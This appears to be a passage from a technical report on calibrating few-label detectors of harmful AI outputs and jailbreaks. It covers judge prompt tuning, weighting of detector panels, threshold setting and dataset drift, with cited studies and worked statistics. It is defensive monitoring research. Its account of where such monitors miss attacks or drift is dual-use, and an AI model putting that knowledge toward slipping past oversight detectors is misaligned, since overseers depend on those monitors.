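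With more labels, tuning a judge's prompt has produced modest gains. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) tried this as a side experiment in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, a paper mainly about combining many judges with learned weights. They used 250 labelled answers and DSPy, a program that generates and tests candidate prompts, to tune prompts for judges that decide whether an answer is correct. DSPy could either change only the instructions or also add three or five worked examples.

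The study measured precision, the share of answers accepted by the judge that are correct. On questions not used in tuning, precision for the best of the tuned judges was on average 3.8% higher than for a judge simply asked to reason step by step. The largest gain was 9%, on a mathematics benchmark. The tuned judges often became more accurate overall too, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers.

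The datasets contain up to 100 answers to each question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues avoided a common error by keeping all answers to a question on the same side of the split. They also spread the 250 labels over as many questions as possible. On the mathematics benchmark, which has 500 problems, the labels covered one answer to each of 250 problems.

The 3.8% is still probably slightly higher than the gain a new user would get. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report the gain of the best judge without explaining how they picked it. If they compared the versions with zero, three and five worked examples on the evaluation questions, some of the best judge's lead was luck. Adding worked examples did not consistently help across datasets, so a developer would also struggle to know in advance which version to use.

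Increasing the share of the dataset available for tuning from 1% to 16% raised precision by an average of only 3.2% on most of the datasets and hardly at all on one of them. A developer with a few dozen labels would probably gain less than 3.8% and could not measure so small a gain reliably, because with 40 accepted answers and a precision of 80%, the standard error is more than 6 percentage points.

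### Why short, ordinary prompts are safer

The uniform bound applies to a list of K prompts that the developer fixed in advance. A rewriting model can produce almost any text, so there is no such list, but a similar bound still holds. Before looking at the labels, give every possible prompt p a weight P(p), so that all the weights add up to at most 1. Then allow each prompt a failure probability of δP(p) in Hoeffding's inequality. These probabilities add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt's score on n labelled examples therefore lies within

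ε(p) = √((ln(1/P(p)) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

of its true rate. If K prompts have equal weights of 1/K, this is the same as the earlier formula.

A language model that hasn't seen the labels can supply the weights, because it assigns a probability to any text. The probability of a prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each additional token increases ln(1/P(p)) and widens the margin. A token with a probability of 1 in 10 adds 2.3 to ln(1/P(p)), and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds 9.2. General instructions in plain language therefore widen the margin only a little, while a strange file name copied from one labelled transcript widens it a lot.

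For δ = 0.05 and tokens with an average probability of 1 in 10, the margins in percentage points are:

| How the developer gets the prompt | 25 examples | 500 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, fixed in advance | 27 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Best of 16 fixed prompts | 36 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Best of 4,480 fixed configurations | 49 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Any prompt of 20 ordinary tokens | 100 | 22 | 5 |
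| Any prompt of 300 ordinary tokens | over 100 | 83 | 19 |

With 25 examples, the bound for a freely written prompt is uninformative because it is no tighter than 100 points, the largest error a score can have. The bound covers the worst case, and real rewriting methods don't search through every possible text. In the experiments of Mitra and Mahmud, the average gain shrank by only 2.7 points between validation and test. The bound is more useful for comparing prompts. If two rewrites have the same validation score, the shorter and more ordinary one has the smaller margin, so the developer has more reason to trust its score.

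A short prompt can still make a worse judge. The bound limits the difference between the validation score and the true rate, and a prompt too short to define harm properly may do badly on both. Length affects the margin only if the labels influenced the text. A developer who writes a detailed 300-token definition before looking at any labels has a single fixed prompt, so the margin on 25 examples is 27 points, the same as for a one-sentence prompt.

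The weights can also come from a language model that has read the original prompt. It will give a fairly high probability to a version with one changed sentence and a very low one to a complete rewrite, so small edits will have much smaller margins. However, the bound no longer holds if the model that supplies the weights has read the labelled examples. A rewriting model that has just read them might give quite a high probability to a rule about timeouts.

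Prompt length doesn't affect the margin if the rewriting model never sees the validation examples. If the model writes three new prompts using only training examples, and the developer then scores these and the original once on 25 other examples, the margin is 32 points however long the prompts are, because all four were fixed without using those 25 examples. If the developer then shows the model the validation errors and asks for another version, that margin doesn't apply to the new prompt, because the model can now write rules for those 25 examples.

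## Combining several detectors with equal or learned weights

A developer who has built several probes or judges can combine their scores, using either a plain average or weights learned from labelled examples. The plain average needs no labels, but it ignores differences in quality between the detectors. Learned weights can take advantage of those differences, but each weight is estimated with some error, and with few labels this error can reduce performance by more than the best weights would improve it.

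A plain average only makes sense if the scores are on the same scale. If a probe's scores run from −10 to 10 and a judge's from 0 to 1, the average will depend mostly on the probe. The developer can fix this by rescaling the scores so that each detector has the same spread on a large set of unlabelled outputs.

### What a wrong weight costs

Suppose that each of two detectors gives the true answer plus an error with mean zero. The errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ. If the first detector gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the combined error has variance

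w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

This is smallest at

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / D, with D = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Any other weight adds D(w − w*)² to the variance. For equal weights, this extra variance is (σ₁² − σ₂²)² / (4D).

If two detectors have variances of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the best weights are 0.59 and 0.41, which give a combined variance of 0.815. Equal weights give 0.824, only about 1% more. If the developer overestimates the first variance by 10% and underestimates the second by 10%, the learned weights become 0.49 and 0.51 and the combined variance rises to 0.826. With the opposite errors, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31 and the combined variance is 0.825. In both cases, the learned weights do slightly worse than equal ones.

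Mistakes of this size are common. With normally distributed errors and 40 labelled outputs, an estimated variance has a standard error of about 23%. If the developer picks the weight that minimises the combined error on n labelled outputs, estimation adds V/(n − 2) to the variance on average, where V is the variance with the best weight. Learned weights therefore beat equal ones on average only if

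n − 2 > 4σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)²

| Error variances | Correlation | Best weight on the first | Variance, equal weights | Variance, best weights | Labels to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.545 | 122 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 92 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.043 | 0.999 | 25 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.750 | 1.000 | 4 |

Whether to learn the weights depends most on how much the detectors differ in quality. When one detector has four times the error variance of the other, a few labels are enough to justify learning the weights.

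Detectors of equal quality that are all equally correlated should get equal weights, however high the correlation. If their quality differs, a higher correlation makes the worse detector less useful, so learned weights become worthwhile sooner. But combining the detectors also helps less. At a correlation of 0.9, the best combination has a variance of 0.999, compared with 1 for the first detector alone.

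Estimation error grows quickly with the number of detectors. With J detectors and n labelled outputs, it adds V(J − 1)/(n − J) on average. For 40 labelled outputs, this is about 3% of V with two detectors, 11% with five and 30% with ten.

### Equal weights in psychology, forecasting and finance

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared regression with a simple sum of standardised predictors, using prior knowledge only to choose the sign of each predictor. For the grades of 90 graduate students, the equally weighted predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the real grades, compared with 0.57 for regression on students it had not been fitted to. For faculty ratings of 111 students, the correlations were 0.48 for equal weights and 0.38 for regression. Regression did better at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis, where data on 861 patients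 were available, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

Economists found the same pattern when they combined forecasts. The review *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that Stock and Watson (2004) found that the best weighting schemes often used little or no data to set the weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. The review also cites Smith and Wallis (2009), who explain that a simple average can beat estimated weights when the best weights are close to equal. Another review, *Forecast combinations* (2022), adds that this explanation also requires the potential gain from the best weights to be small, and cites Elliott (2011), who shows that it often is.

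In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 methods of choosing investment portfolio weights on seven datasets, and none consistently beat splitting the money equally. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they estimated that the standard optimised portfolio would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Weights for detectors are probably easier to learn, because optimising a portfolio also requires estimates of each asset's expected return, which are very noisy.

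### Weaver: learning weights from agreement

The strongest evidence for weighting AI detectors comes from Weaver, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues developed in the study that also tuned judge prompts. A language model wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 verifiers scored them. The verifiers were judges and reward models (models trained to score answers by human preference). Weaver weighted and combined their scores, and picked a correct answer for 87.7% of questions on average across four benchmarks. A plain average of scores from the ten reward models ranked highest on a public leaderboard did so for 69.1%.

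The weights explain only part of this difference, because Weaver also used more verifiers, discarded poor ones and turned scores into yes-or-no votes. When both methods combined the same verifiers, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points.

Fitting the weights to a few labels worked badly. With labels for every answer, fitted weights beat the plain average by a mean of 7.8 points, though this is probably too high because the weights were fitted and tested on the same answers. With labels for only 1% of the questions, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. With so few labels, logistic regression picked a correct answer 70.5% of the time on the mathematics benchmark, which is worse than taking the model's first answer (78.0%). The labels covered about 500 answers, but these came from only five questions.

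Weaver avoids this problem by estimating accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It assumes that their mistakes are independent once one knows whether an answer is correct. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, aᵢ the probability that verifier i accepts a correct answer, and bᵢ the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. Then

P(i accepts) = πaᵢ + (1 − π)bᵢ

P(i and j both accept) = πaᵢaⱼ + (1 − π)bᵢbⱼ

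Weaver estimates the left-hand sides from unlabelled answers and π from labels for 5 to 10 questions. It then searches for the values of a and b that best fit all the equations. With 33 verifiers, there are 561 equations for 66 unknowns.

A simple case shows why this works. Suppose half the answers are correct, and three verifiers have accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃ on both correct and incorrect answers. If the first two agree on a share A₁₂ of answers, then

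2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

and the other pairs follow the same rule. Say that verifiers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If the verifiers are better than chance, p₁ is 90%, and the same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the others.

Under the independence assumption, the best weight for each vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), or 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85 here. Any two of these add up to more than the third, so the weighted vote always gives the same verdict as a simple majority, even though the accuracies differ by up to 20 points. If the first verifier were 95% accurate, its weight of 2.94 would exceed the other two combined, and the weighted vote would be right 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the majority. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) makes the similar point that two sets of weights must be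 very different before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully.

Weaver had favourable conditions because the accuracies of its larger set of verifiers spanned about 29 points on average, and the correlation between their scores averaged only about 0.03. Much of the gain came from removing bad verifiers. In one comparison, discarding those that accepted or rejected nearly everything raised the average success rate from 79.4% to 85.2%.

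Learning from agreement can fail badly when detectors share mistakes. Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 are identical and right 70% of the time, while verifier 3 is independent and right 90% of the time. The first two always agree, and each agrees with the third 66% of the time. The calculation then gives the identical pair an accuracy of 100% and the best verifier only 66%. Labelling 40 outputs could reveal this error, because the true 20-point difference in accuracy is more than two standard errors at that sample size.

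### Averaged and weighted judge panels

Judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models carried as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. By the formula for effective sample size, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.33 to 0.44. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent errors would have made this about 0.02%. The panel did no better than its best member. Weighting the judges according to their correlations helped on one dataset but hurt on others.

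Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested three ways to combine five judges' ratings of summaries, dialogue and translations. One was the plain mean. Another was Dawid–Skene, a classic method that estimates how often each judge gives each rating for each true rating. On a five-point scale, this takes a table of 25 cells per judge. Ahn's own method, AGORA, describes each judge with only five numbers and shrinks the influence of judges that seem uninformative. Both learn from agreement and use no human labels. The table shows the average correlation with human ratings over 30 random panels:

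| Benchmark | Items rated | Plain mean | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 50 | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.518 |
| Summaries | 200 | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.547 |
| Dialogue | 50 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.718 |
| Dialogue | 200 | 0.703 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Translation | 50 | 0.442 | 0.423 | 0.442 |
| Translation | 200 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.429 |

With 50 items, Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain mean on all three benchmarks, while AGORA matched or slightly beat the mean. Weighting mattered much more when the panels contained bad judges. As Ahn added judges that gave random ratings, up to eight of them, the plain mean's correlation on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

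Two other studies favour weighting. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) used 18 judges to rank 45 models. Weighting the judges by estimated reliability always did at least as well as treating them equally, and helped most when there were few comparisons. The method learns reliability from the judges' own comparisons, not from human labels, so this result doesn't contradict the case for equal weights when human labels are few. In simulations with independent judges, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that an equal vote was nearly optimal when all the judges were strong and similar, but could do much worse than a weighted vote when they differed.

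Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, learned weights for seven judges from human labels. With 400 to 800 labels for fitting, the plain average was nearly as good as the best learned weights on three of four benchmarks. For example, the mean squared error on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers was 0.231 for the average and 0.228 for the best learned weights. The fourth benchmark, LLMBar, tests whether judges recognise the answer that follows an instruction. With 300 labels, the best learned weights had an error of 0.181 there, while the average had an error of 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

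The LLMBar results also suggest roughly how many labels a very uneven panel needs. With 16 labels, a simple method that learns one reliability weight per judge had an error of 0.260, worse than always predicting 50%. With 64 labels, its error was 0.205, well below that of the plain average.

Choosing the weighting method from the same few labels usually increased the error. Zhu and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the method and the number of judges, and compared the result with a method fixed in advance for each type of task. With 16 or 64 labels, the fixed method had the lower error in seven of eight tests. The fixed method may have had an unfair advantage, because similar methods had done well on these benchmarks with more labels.

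More flexible combinations need even more data. Zhu and colleagues also tried estimating a separate probability for every pattern of verdicts. This method can capture interactions, such as a judge that is reliable only when another judge disagrees with it. But when seven judges were used to recognise safe answers to harmful requests, 21% of new answers produced a pattern of verdicts that had not appeared among the 96 labelled answers. Across the paper's four main benchmarks, simpler combinations had a lower average error than this method in 16 of 20 comparisons.

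### When learned weights are worth it

With a few dozen labels, a developer should usually start from equal weights and look for detectors that are much worse than the rest. Forty independent labelled outputs are usually enough to tell a detector that is right 50% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, but weights based on the gap between one at 80% and one at 85% would mostly reflect chance.

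Unlabelled outputs can help show whether the detectors differ enough. Ahn calculated each judge's average correlation with the other judges, then divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. AGORA tended to gain more over the plain mean when this ratio was higher. Across panels, the rank correlation between the ratio and the gain was 0.73 for summaries and 0.61 for dialogue. However, detectors with the same blind spots will also agree closely, so the developer needs some labels to check that the detector that disagrees with the rest is really the worst.

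Dropping a detector gives it a weight of zero, which can waste information. In simulations with 30 judges of nearly equal accuracy, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that keeping them all with learned weights was 3.2 points more accurate than the best rule for dropping some. Judges this similar in accuracy get nearly equal weights, so a plain average would probably have kept most of that advantage.

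The choice also depends on what the developer wants from the combination. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, distinguish combining forecasts to match the best one from combining them to beat it. If one detector is clearly best and the others add little, the developer only needs to identify it, which may take few labels. Beating the best detector requires others whose errors differ, and tuning their weights takes many more labels. Qian and colleagues propose including the simple average among the candidates, which largely avoids the added error from estimating weights when equal weights are already good.

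## Setting the alarm threshold from few examples

The alarm threshold is often the least certain choice in a detector built from few labels, because it depends mostly on the few examples that score close to it. The other examples help train the detector and rank its outputs, but they give little information about where to set the threshold.

### How far off a threshold can be

Suppose a developer has 80 harmless outputs and sets the threshold at the highest score among them, so that the detector flags only outputs with higher scores. If a new harmless output comes from the same source, each of the 81 outputs is equally likely to have the highest score. The new one therefore causes a false alarm with probability 1/81, or 1.2%. With n harmless examples, the expected false positive rate is

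1 / (n + 1)

This is an average over all the sets of 80 the developer might have collected, and a single set can give a much worse threshold. The false positive rate exceeds x only if none of the n examples falls in the top fraction x of harmless scores, and the probability of that is (1 − x)ⁿ. For n = 80, this probability is 5% when x is 3.7%, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3.7%.

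A lower threshold catches more harmful outputs. If it flags k of the n harmless examples, the expected rate on new ones is (k + 1)/(n + 1):

| Harmless examples | Flagged among them | Expected rate on new ones | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 80 | 4 (5%) | 6.2% | 11.1% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 (1%) | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 30 (1%) | 1.0% | 1.4% |

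These figures hold only if the examples are independent and come from the same source as the outputs the detector will score in use. If the 80 outputs come from 8 scenarios and the correlation within scenarios is 0.3, the effective sample size is about 22, and the limit for the top-score threshold rises from 3.7% to roughly 13%.

An uncertain threshold also makes the true positive rate uncertain. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 2.5, which gives an AUC of 0.96. With the threshold at the highest of 80 harmless scores, the detector typically catches about 55% of harmful outputs. But the true positive rate depends on which 80 harmless outputs the developer collected, and in about a third of cases it is below 36% or above 69%.

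Real detectors can be even more sensitive to the choice of threshold. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests). One of them, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama-2, a threshold that flagged 5.4% of 500 harmless prompts caught 11.4% of one family of attacks. A threshold that flagged 7.6%, only 11 more harmless prompts, caught every attack in that family.

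A wrong label near the threshold can therefore make the detector much worse. If one of the 80 "harmless" outputs is really harmful and has the highest score, the threshold will be too high to catch others like it. Such errors can be common even in professionally labelled data. Lewis, Yang and colleagues (2004) found 6,271 pairs of stories with the same headline and text in *RCV1*, a collection of about 800,000 news stories, and 4,182 of these pairs had different topic labels. They suspect that duplicated stories contain more errors than others. A developer can reduce this risk with little effort by rereading the few outputs labelled harmless that have the highest scores.

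### The rule of three

If a detector with a fixed threshold raises no false alarms on n harmless examples, one can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. This bound, called the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05 for x. Claiming a rate below 1% takes about 300 harmless examples without a false alarm, and a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The same limit applies when the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among the harmless examples, even though this guarantees zero false alarms on those examples. It no longer applies if the developer also uses those examples to choose the detector. If the developer tries 50 configurations on the same 80 outputs and sets each one's threshold at its own highest score, the limit that covers all 50 is 8.3%.

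For the true positive rate, the rule applies to missed harmful outputs. With 20 harmful examples, the lower limits at 95% confidence are:

| Caught out of 20 | True positive rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 19 | 78% |
| 18 | 72% |
| 16 | 60% |

Even a perfect result on 20 examples isn't enough to show that the detector catches 90% of harmful outputs. Showing this would take 29 harmful examples with none missed.

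These limits hold only if the harmful examples were not used to build the detector or set the threshold. This is a good reason to set the threshold using only harmless examples, which leaves the harmful ones available for a fair test.

### Why F1 is a risky target

Instead of fixing a false positive rate, developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score. With tp true positives, fp false positives and fn missed harmful examples,

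F1 = 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn)

The F1 score depends on how common harmful outputs are. Take a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. If 20% of the labelled outputs are harmful, 80% of its alarms are correct and its F1 is 0.80. If 0.1% of real traffic is harmful, only 1.6% of its alarms are correct and its F1 is 0.03. A threshold that maximises F1 on the labelled set will therefore usually be too low for real traffic.

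Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can achieve. The worse the classifier, the lower this threshold, and if the scores contain no information, F1 is highest when the classifier flags everything.

They saw this happen when assigning 26,853 subject terms to medical articles. Their thresholds maximised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate terms. The best F1 for "Platypus" was only about 0.0005, so its threshold was about 0.0002. The system assigned some rare terms like this one to more than a third of all test documents. A developer who averages F1 over several kinds of harm could get the same result for a kind the detector can't recognise.

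Sampling error can also push the threshold in the opposite direction. If a harmful example happens to have the highest score, flagging only that example gives perfect precision. With a useless classifier and a label that applies to 1% of examples, this can beat flagging everything on any set of fewer than about 10,000 examples. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse. In their simulations with very rare labels, the chosen thresholds flagged only a small fraction of examples, even though each was chosen using a million examples.

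### One threshold for each class

A developer who wants to detect several kinds of harm can set a separate threshold for each. Researchers in text categorisation have studied for decades how to set such thresholds, because a document can have many topics and some topics are very rare.

Fan and Lin (2007), in *A Study on Threshold Selection for Multi-label Classification*, trained a separate classifier for each label on ten datasets with 6 to 101 labels. They compared the default threshold of zero with thresholds tuned for each label by five-fold cross-validation. Tuning raised macro-F1 on all ten datasets, from an average of 0.34 to 0.44, so a poor default can make macro-F1 much lower.

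But tuning failed badly on some rare labels. For one label, which applied to 28 of 5,000 training documents, the tuned threshold caught 20 of the 27 relevant test documents but also flagged 3,097 irrelevant ones.

Lin and Lin (2023) explain why in *On the Thresholding Strategy for Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification*. F1 is zero when a classifier catches no positives, however few false alarms it raises, so any threshold that catches even one positive scores higher. In one of their validation sets, which had two positives, the threshold with the highest F1 caught one and raised 1,419 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.0014.

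Yang proposed a fallback rule for such cases in 2001. If the best F1 for a label on the validation data is below a chosen minimum, the developer ignores the tuned threshold. One version of the rule then never assigns the label, and another uses the highest score in the validation data as the threshold. In Fan and Lin's experiments, the second version eliminated all 3,097 false alarms but also missed all 27 relevant documents.

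The same fallback often lowered the threshold for labels with five or fewer training examples. Some validation folds contained no positives for these labels, so every threshold had an F1 of zero and the rule used the highest negative score as the threshold, which was usually below the default. For a label with two training examples, the fallback caught one of the two relevant test documents but raised two false alarms, while the tuned threshold had caught neither document.

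The minimum F1 is itself a setting, which Lewis and colleagues chose separately for each label by adding another layer of cross-validation. Fan and Lin found that a fixed minimum of 0.1 performed similarly, with an equal or higher macro-F1 on all ten datasets.

Setting a separate threshold for each detector also increases the total number of false alarms. Suppose ten detectors for different harms score the same 80 harmless outputs, and each detector's threshold is set at its highest score. Each detector flags 1.2% of new harmless outputs on average, but together they could flag up to 12%. If all the scores are on a comparable scale, the developer can instead take the highest of the ten scores for each output and set one threshold on that. The expected overall false alarm rate is then 1.2%, although a detector with generally high scores could push the threshold too high for the others.

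### Sharing information between classes

Between one common threshold and fully separate ones, a developer can move each class's threshold part of the way towards the average. Suppose the ideal thresholds vary between classes with standard deviation τ, and each estimate has a standard error σ. The best weight on a class's own estimate is then the same ratio as for shrinking a configuration's lead:

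τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The rest of the weight goes to the common value. The standard error of a threshold set for a false positive rate α is approximately

σ = √(α(1 − α)/n) / f

where f is the density of harmless scores at the threshold. Scores are sparse in the tail, so f is small there and the error is large. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, α = 5% and n = 80, σ is about 0.24, about twice the standard error of the mean score.

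If τ is 0.2, a class's own estimate should get a weight of 42%. The typical error is then 0.15, compared with 0.24 for separate thresholds and 0.20 for a common one. With 1,000 harmless examples per class, the weight rises to 90%. The calculation assumes that the common value is known, which is reasonable only with many classes.

The developer can estimate τ from how much the separate thresholds vary. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector for language models, uses one threshold for all its datasets. It also finds the threshold each dataset would need for the same false positive rate, and reports the standard deviation of the differences from the shared threshold. A large standard deviation suggests that a single threshold suits some datasets poorly. But on small datasets, much of the variation is sampling error, so the developer should subtract σ² from the squared standard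 deviation to estimate τ².

Lin and Lin tested a related way of sharing information. They added constants a and b to F1:

(a + 2tp) / (b + 2tp + fp + fn)

With a = b = 1, flagging nothing scores 1/3 in their example with two positives, while the threshold with 1,419 false alarms scores 0.002. More generally, they proved that the chosen threshold can't produce more than 2(b + p)/a − 1 false alarms per true positive, where p is the number of positives, which gives a limit of five in the example.

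They chose a and b by cross-validation, separately for each label or once for all labels. The table shows results on EUR-Lex, a collection of legal texts with 3,956 labels, 64% of which have fewer than ten training examples. Micro-F1 pools the errors from all labels, so thousands of false alarms on rare labels lower it a lot.

| Thresholds on EUR-Lex | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 52.6 | 17.4 |
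| Tuned separately for F1 | 21.8 | 27.1 |
| Yang's fallback | 56.4 | 27.5 |
| Fallback to the highest negative score | 56.6 | 28.0 |
| Smoothed F1, constants chosen per label | 38.6 | 28.1 |
| Smoothed F1, constants shared | 56.9 | 28.7 |

Sharing the two constants across labels raised micro-F1 by 18 points over choosing them per label, though each label in the last row still had its own threshold. The simple fallback to the highest negative score did nearly as well without smoothing. On datasets with few rare labels, the differences were much smaller, and shared constants did not always give the best micro-F1.

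### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out examples to limit how often a model makes a certain kind of error. For a detector, the developer sorts the n harmless scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. The expected false positive rate is then at most α, whatever the distribution of scores and however poor the detector. With 80 examples and α = 5%, the threshold is the 77th score, so the detector flags three of the 80. With α = 1%, the formula asks for the 81st score, which doesn't exist, so the detector can't flag anything. A target of 1% takes at least 99 examples, and a target of 0.1% takes at least 999.

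This guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of examples. With 80 examples and α = 5%, the actual rate could be as high as 9.4% at 95% confidence.

*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a method with a stronger guarantee. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the method takes a trained model and controls a chosen risk, which is the average of some loss over new data. Here the risk is the false positive rate. The developer lists candidate thresholds in advance and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its false positive rate is above α. If a threshold flags k of the n harmless examples, the p-value is the probability of k or fewer false alarms when the true rate is exactly α. The developer can start with the highest threshold, work down, and stop at the first one whose p-value is above 5%. The last threshold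 to pass then has a false positive rate of at most α with 95% confidence.

With 80 examples and α = 5%, a threshold with no false alarms passes with a p-value of 1.7%, but a single false alarm raises this to 8.6% and the threshold fails. The stronger guarantee allows no false alarms, where the conformal threshold allowed three. For the detector with normally distributed scores and an AUC of 0.96, this typically lowers the true positive rate from about 79% to 55%. For α = 1%, no threshold can pass with fewer than 299 examples.

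The method can also account for choosing between detectors, but this takes more data. With 50 configurations and a simple correction for multiple tests, each configuration needs a p-value below 0.1%. For α = 5%, no configuration can reach this with 80 examples. It would take 135 harmless examples with no false alarms.

Both guarantees hold only if new outputs resemble the calibration examples. Using independent examples is the safest way to meet this condition. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), which uses similar methods to decide when a model should stop reasoning, notes that distribution shift tends to break all such guarantees.

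It also shows how a second threshold can undermine the first. Suppose a system accepts 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and a second filter then removes 10% of the wrong answers and 30% of the correct ones. Of the 72 answers left, 9 are wrong, so the error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. A developer who combines two filters should therefore calibrate them together.

### Thresholds that drift between datasets

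A difference between calibration data and real traffic can matter more than the number of examples. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then tested them on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. Across four language models, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, and a linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8%. Chance variation from using only 200 calibration prompts would rarely push the measured rate above about 9%.

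Calibrating on a different part of ToxicChat brought the rates close to 5%. When the researchers gave MTK only as many ToxicChat prompts as they had used from Dolly, its false positive rate was still lower than with the Dolly threshold. The gap therefore came from the source of the prompts, and collecting more Dolly prompts would not have fixed it.

With the corrected thresholds, the detectors also proved weaker than they had seemed. The linear probe's average detection rate across 12 families of attacks fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna.

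A probe can rank outputs well on new data while its threshold is badly wrong. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) trained probes in 20 domains and tested each in the other 19. The AUC was at least 0.79 for all 380 pairs, and the average was nearly as high as within a single domain. Thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate gave a median rate of 7% in other domains, but the rate reached 26% to 31% in the worst twentieth of cases.

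*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found similar drift in a guardrail that compares the text of AI agents' replies. The calibrated threshold raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. If new replies had come from the same source, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the false positive rate at about 1.6%. On new request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of the first model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the second's. The stricter threshold also cut true detections for the first model from 11 out of 19 to 1. In an earlier test where calibration and test replies shared templates, the guardrail raised no false alarms but missed all 13 replies it should have caught.

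Kramár and colleagues deliberately chose their thresholds on data unlike their test data, so their reported error rates include some of this drift.

Developers who have real traffic can use it unlabelled to set the threshold, because nearly all of it is usually harmless. If at most 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a threshold that flags 1% of it has a false positive rate between 0.9% and 1% on that traffic. Several thousand unlabelled outputs are therefore enough to set the false positive rate quite precisely, leaving the few labelled harmful outputs for measuring how many the detector catches.

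## Whether detectors transfer to new kinds of data

Both the weights and the threshold of a detector can be wrong for a new source of data, even if the detector did not overfit the labelled sample. The detector may rely on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with harm throughout the developer's sources but not elsewhere. For example, if all the harmless training prompts are office emails, a probe can classify the developer's prompts almost perfectly by recognising emails.

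More labels from the same sources reduce overfitting to the sample, but they don't remove shortcuts such as recognising emails. A validation set from those sources won't reveal such a shortcut either, because it works just as well there.

### Why simple probes learn shortcuts

Suppose each text has two independent features, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One measures harm and averages 1 point higher in harmful texts. The other measures writing style and averages 3 points higher in the harmful training texts, only because they came from a different website. A difference-of-means probe gives these features weights of 1 and 3. Because the features have equal spreads and are uncorrelated, these are also the best linear weights for texts from the training sources.

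If the average scores of the two classes differ by d standard deviations, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this probe with one that uses only the harm feature:

| Style difference between harmful and harmless texts | AUC, both features | AUC, harm feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (training sources) | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 0 (new source) | 0.59 | 0.76 |
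| −1 (new source) | 0.33 | 0.76 |

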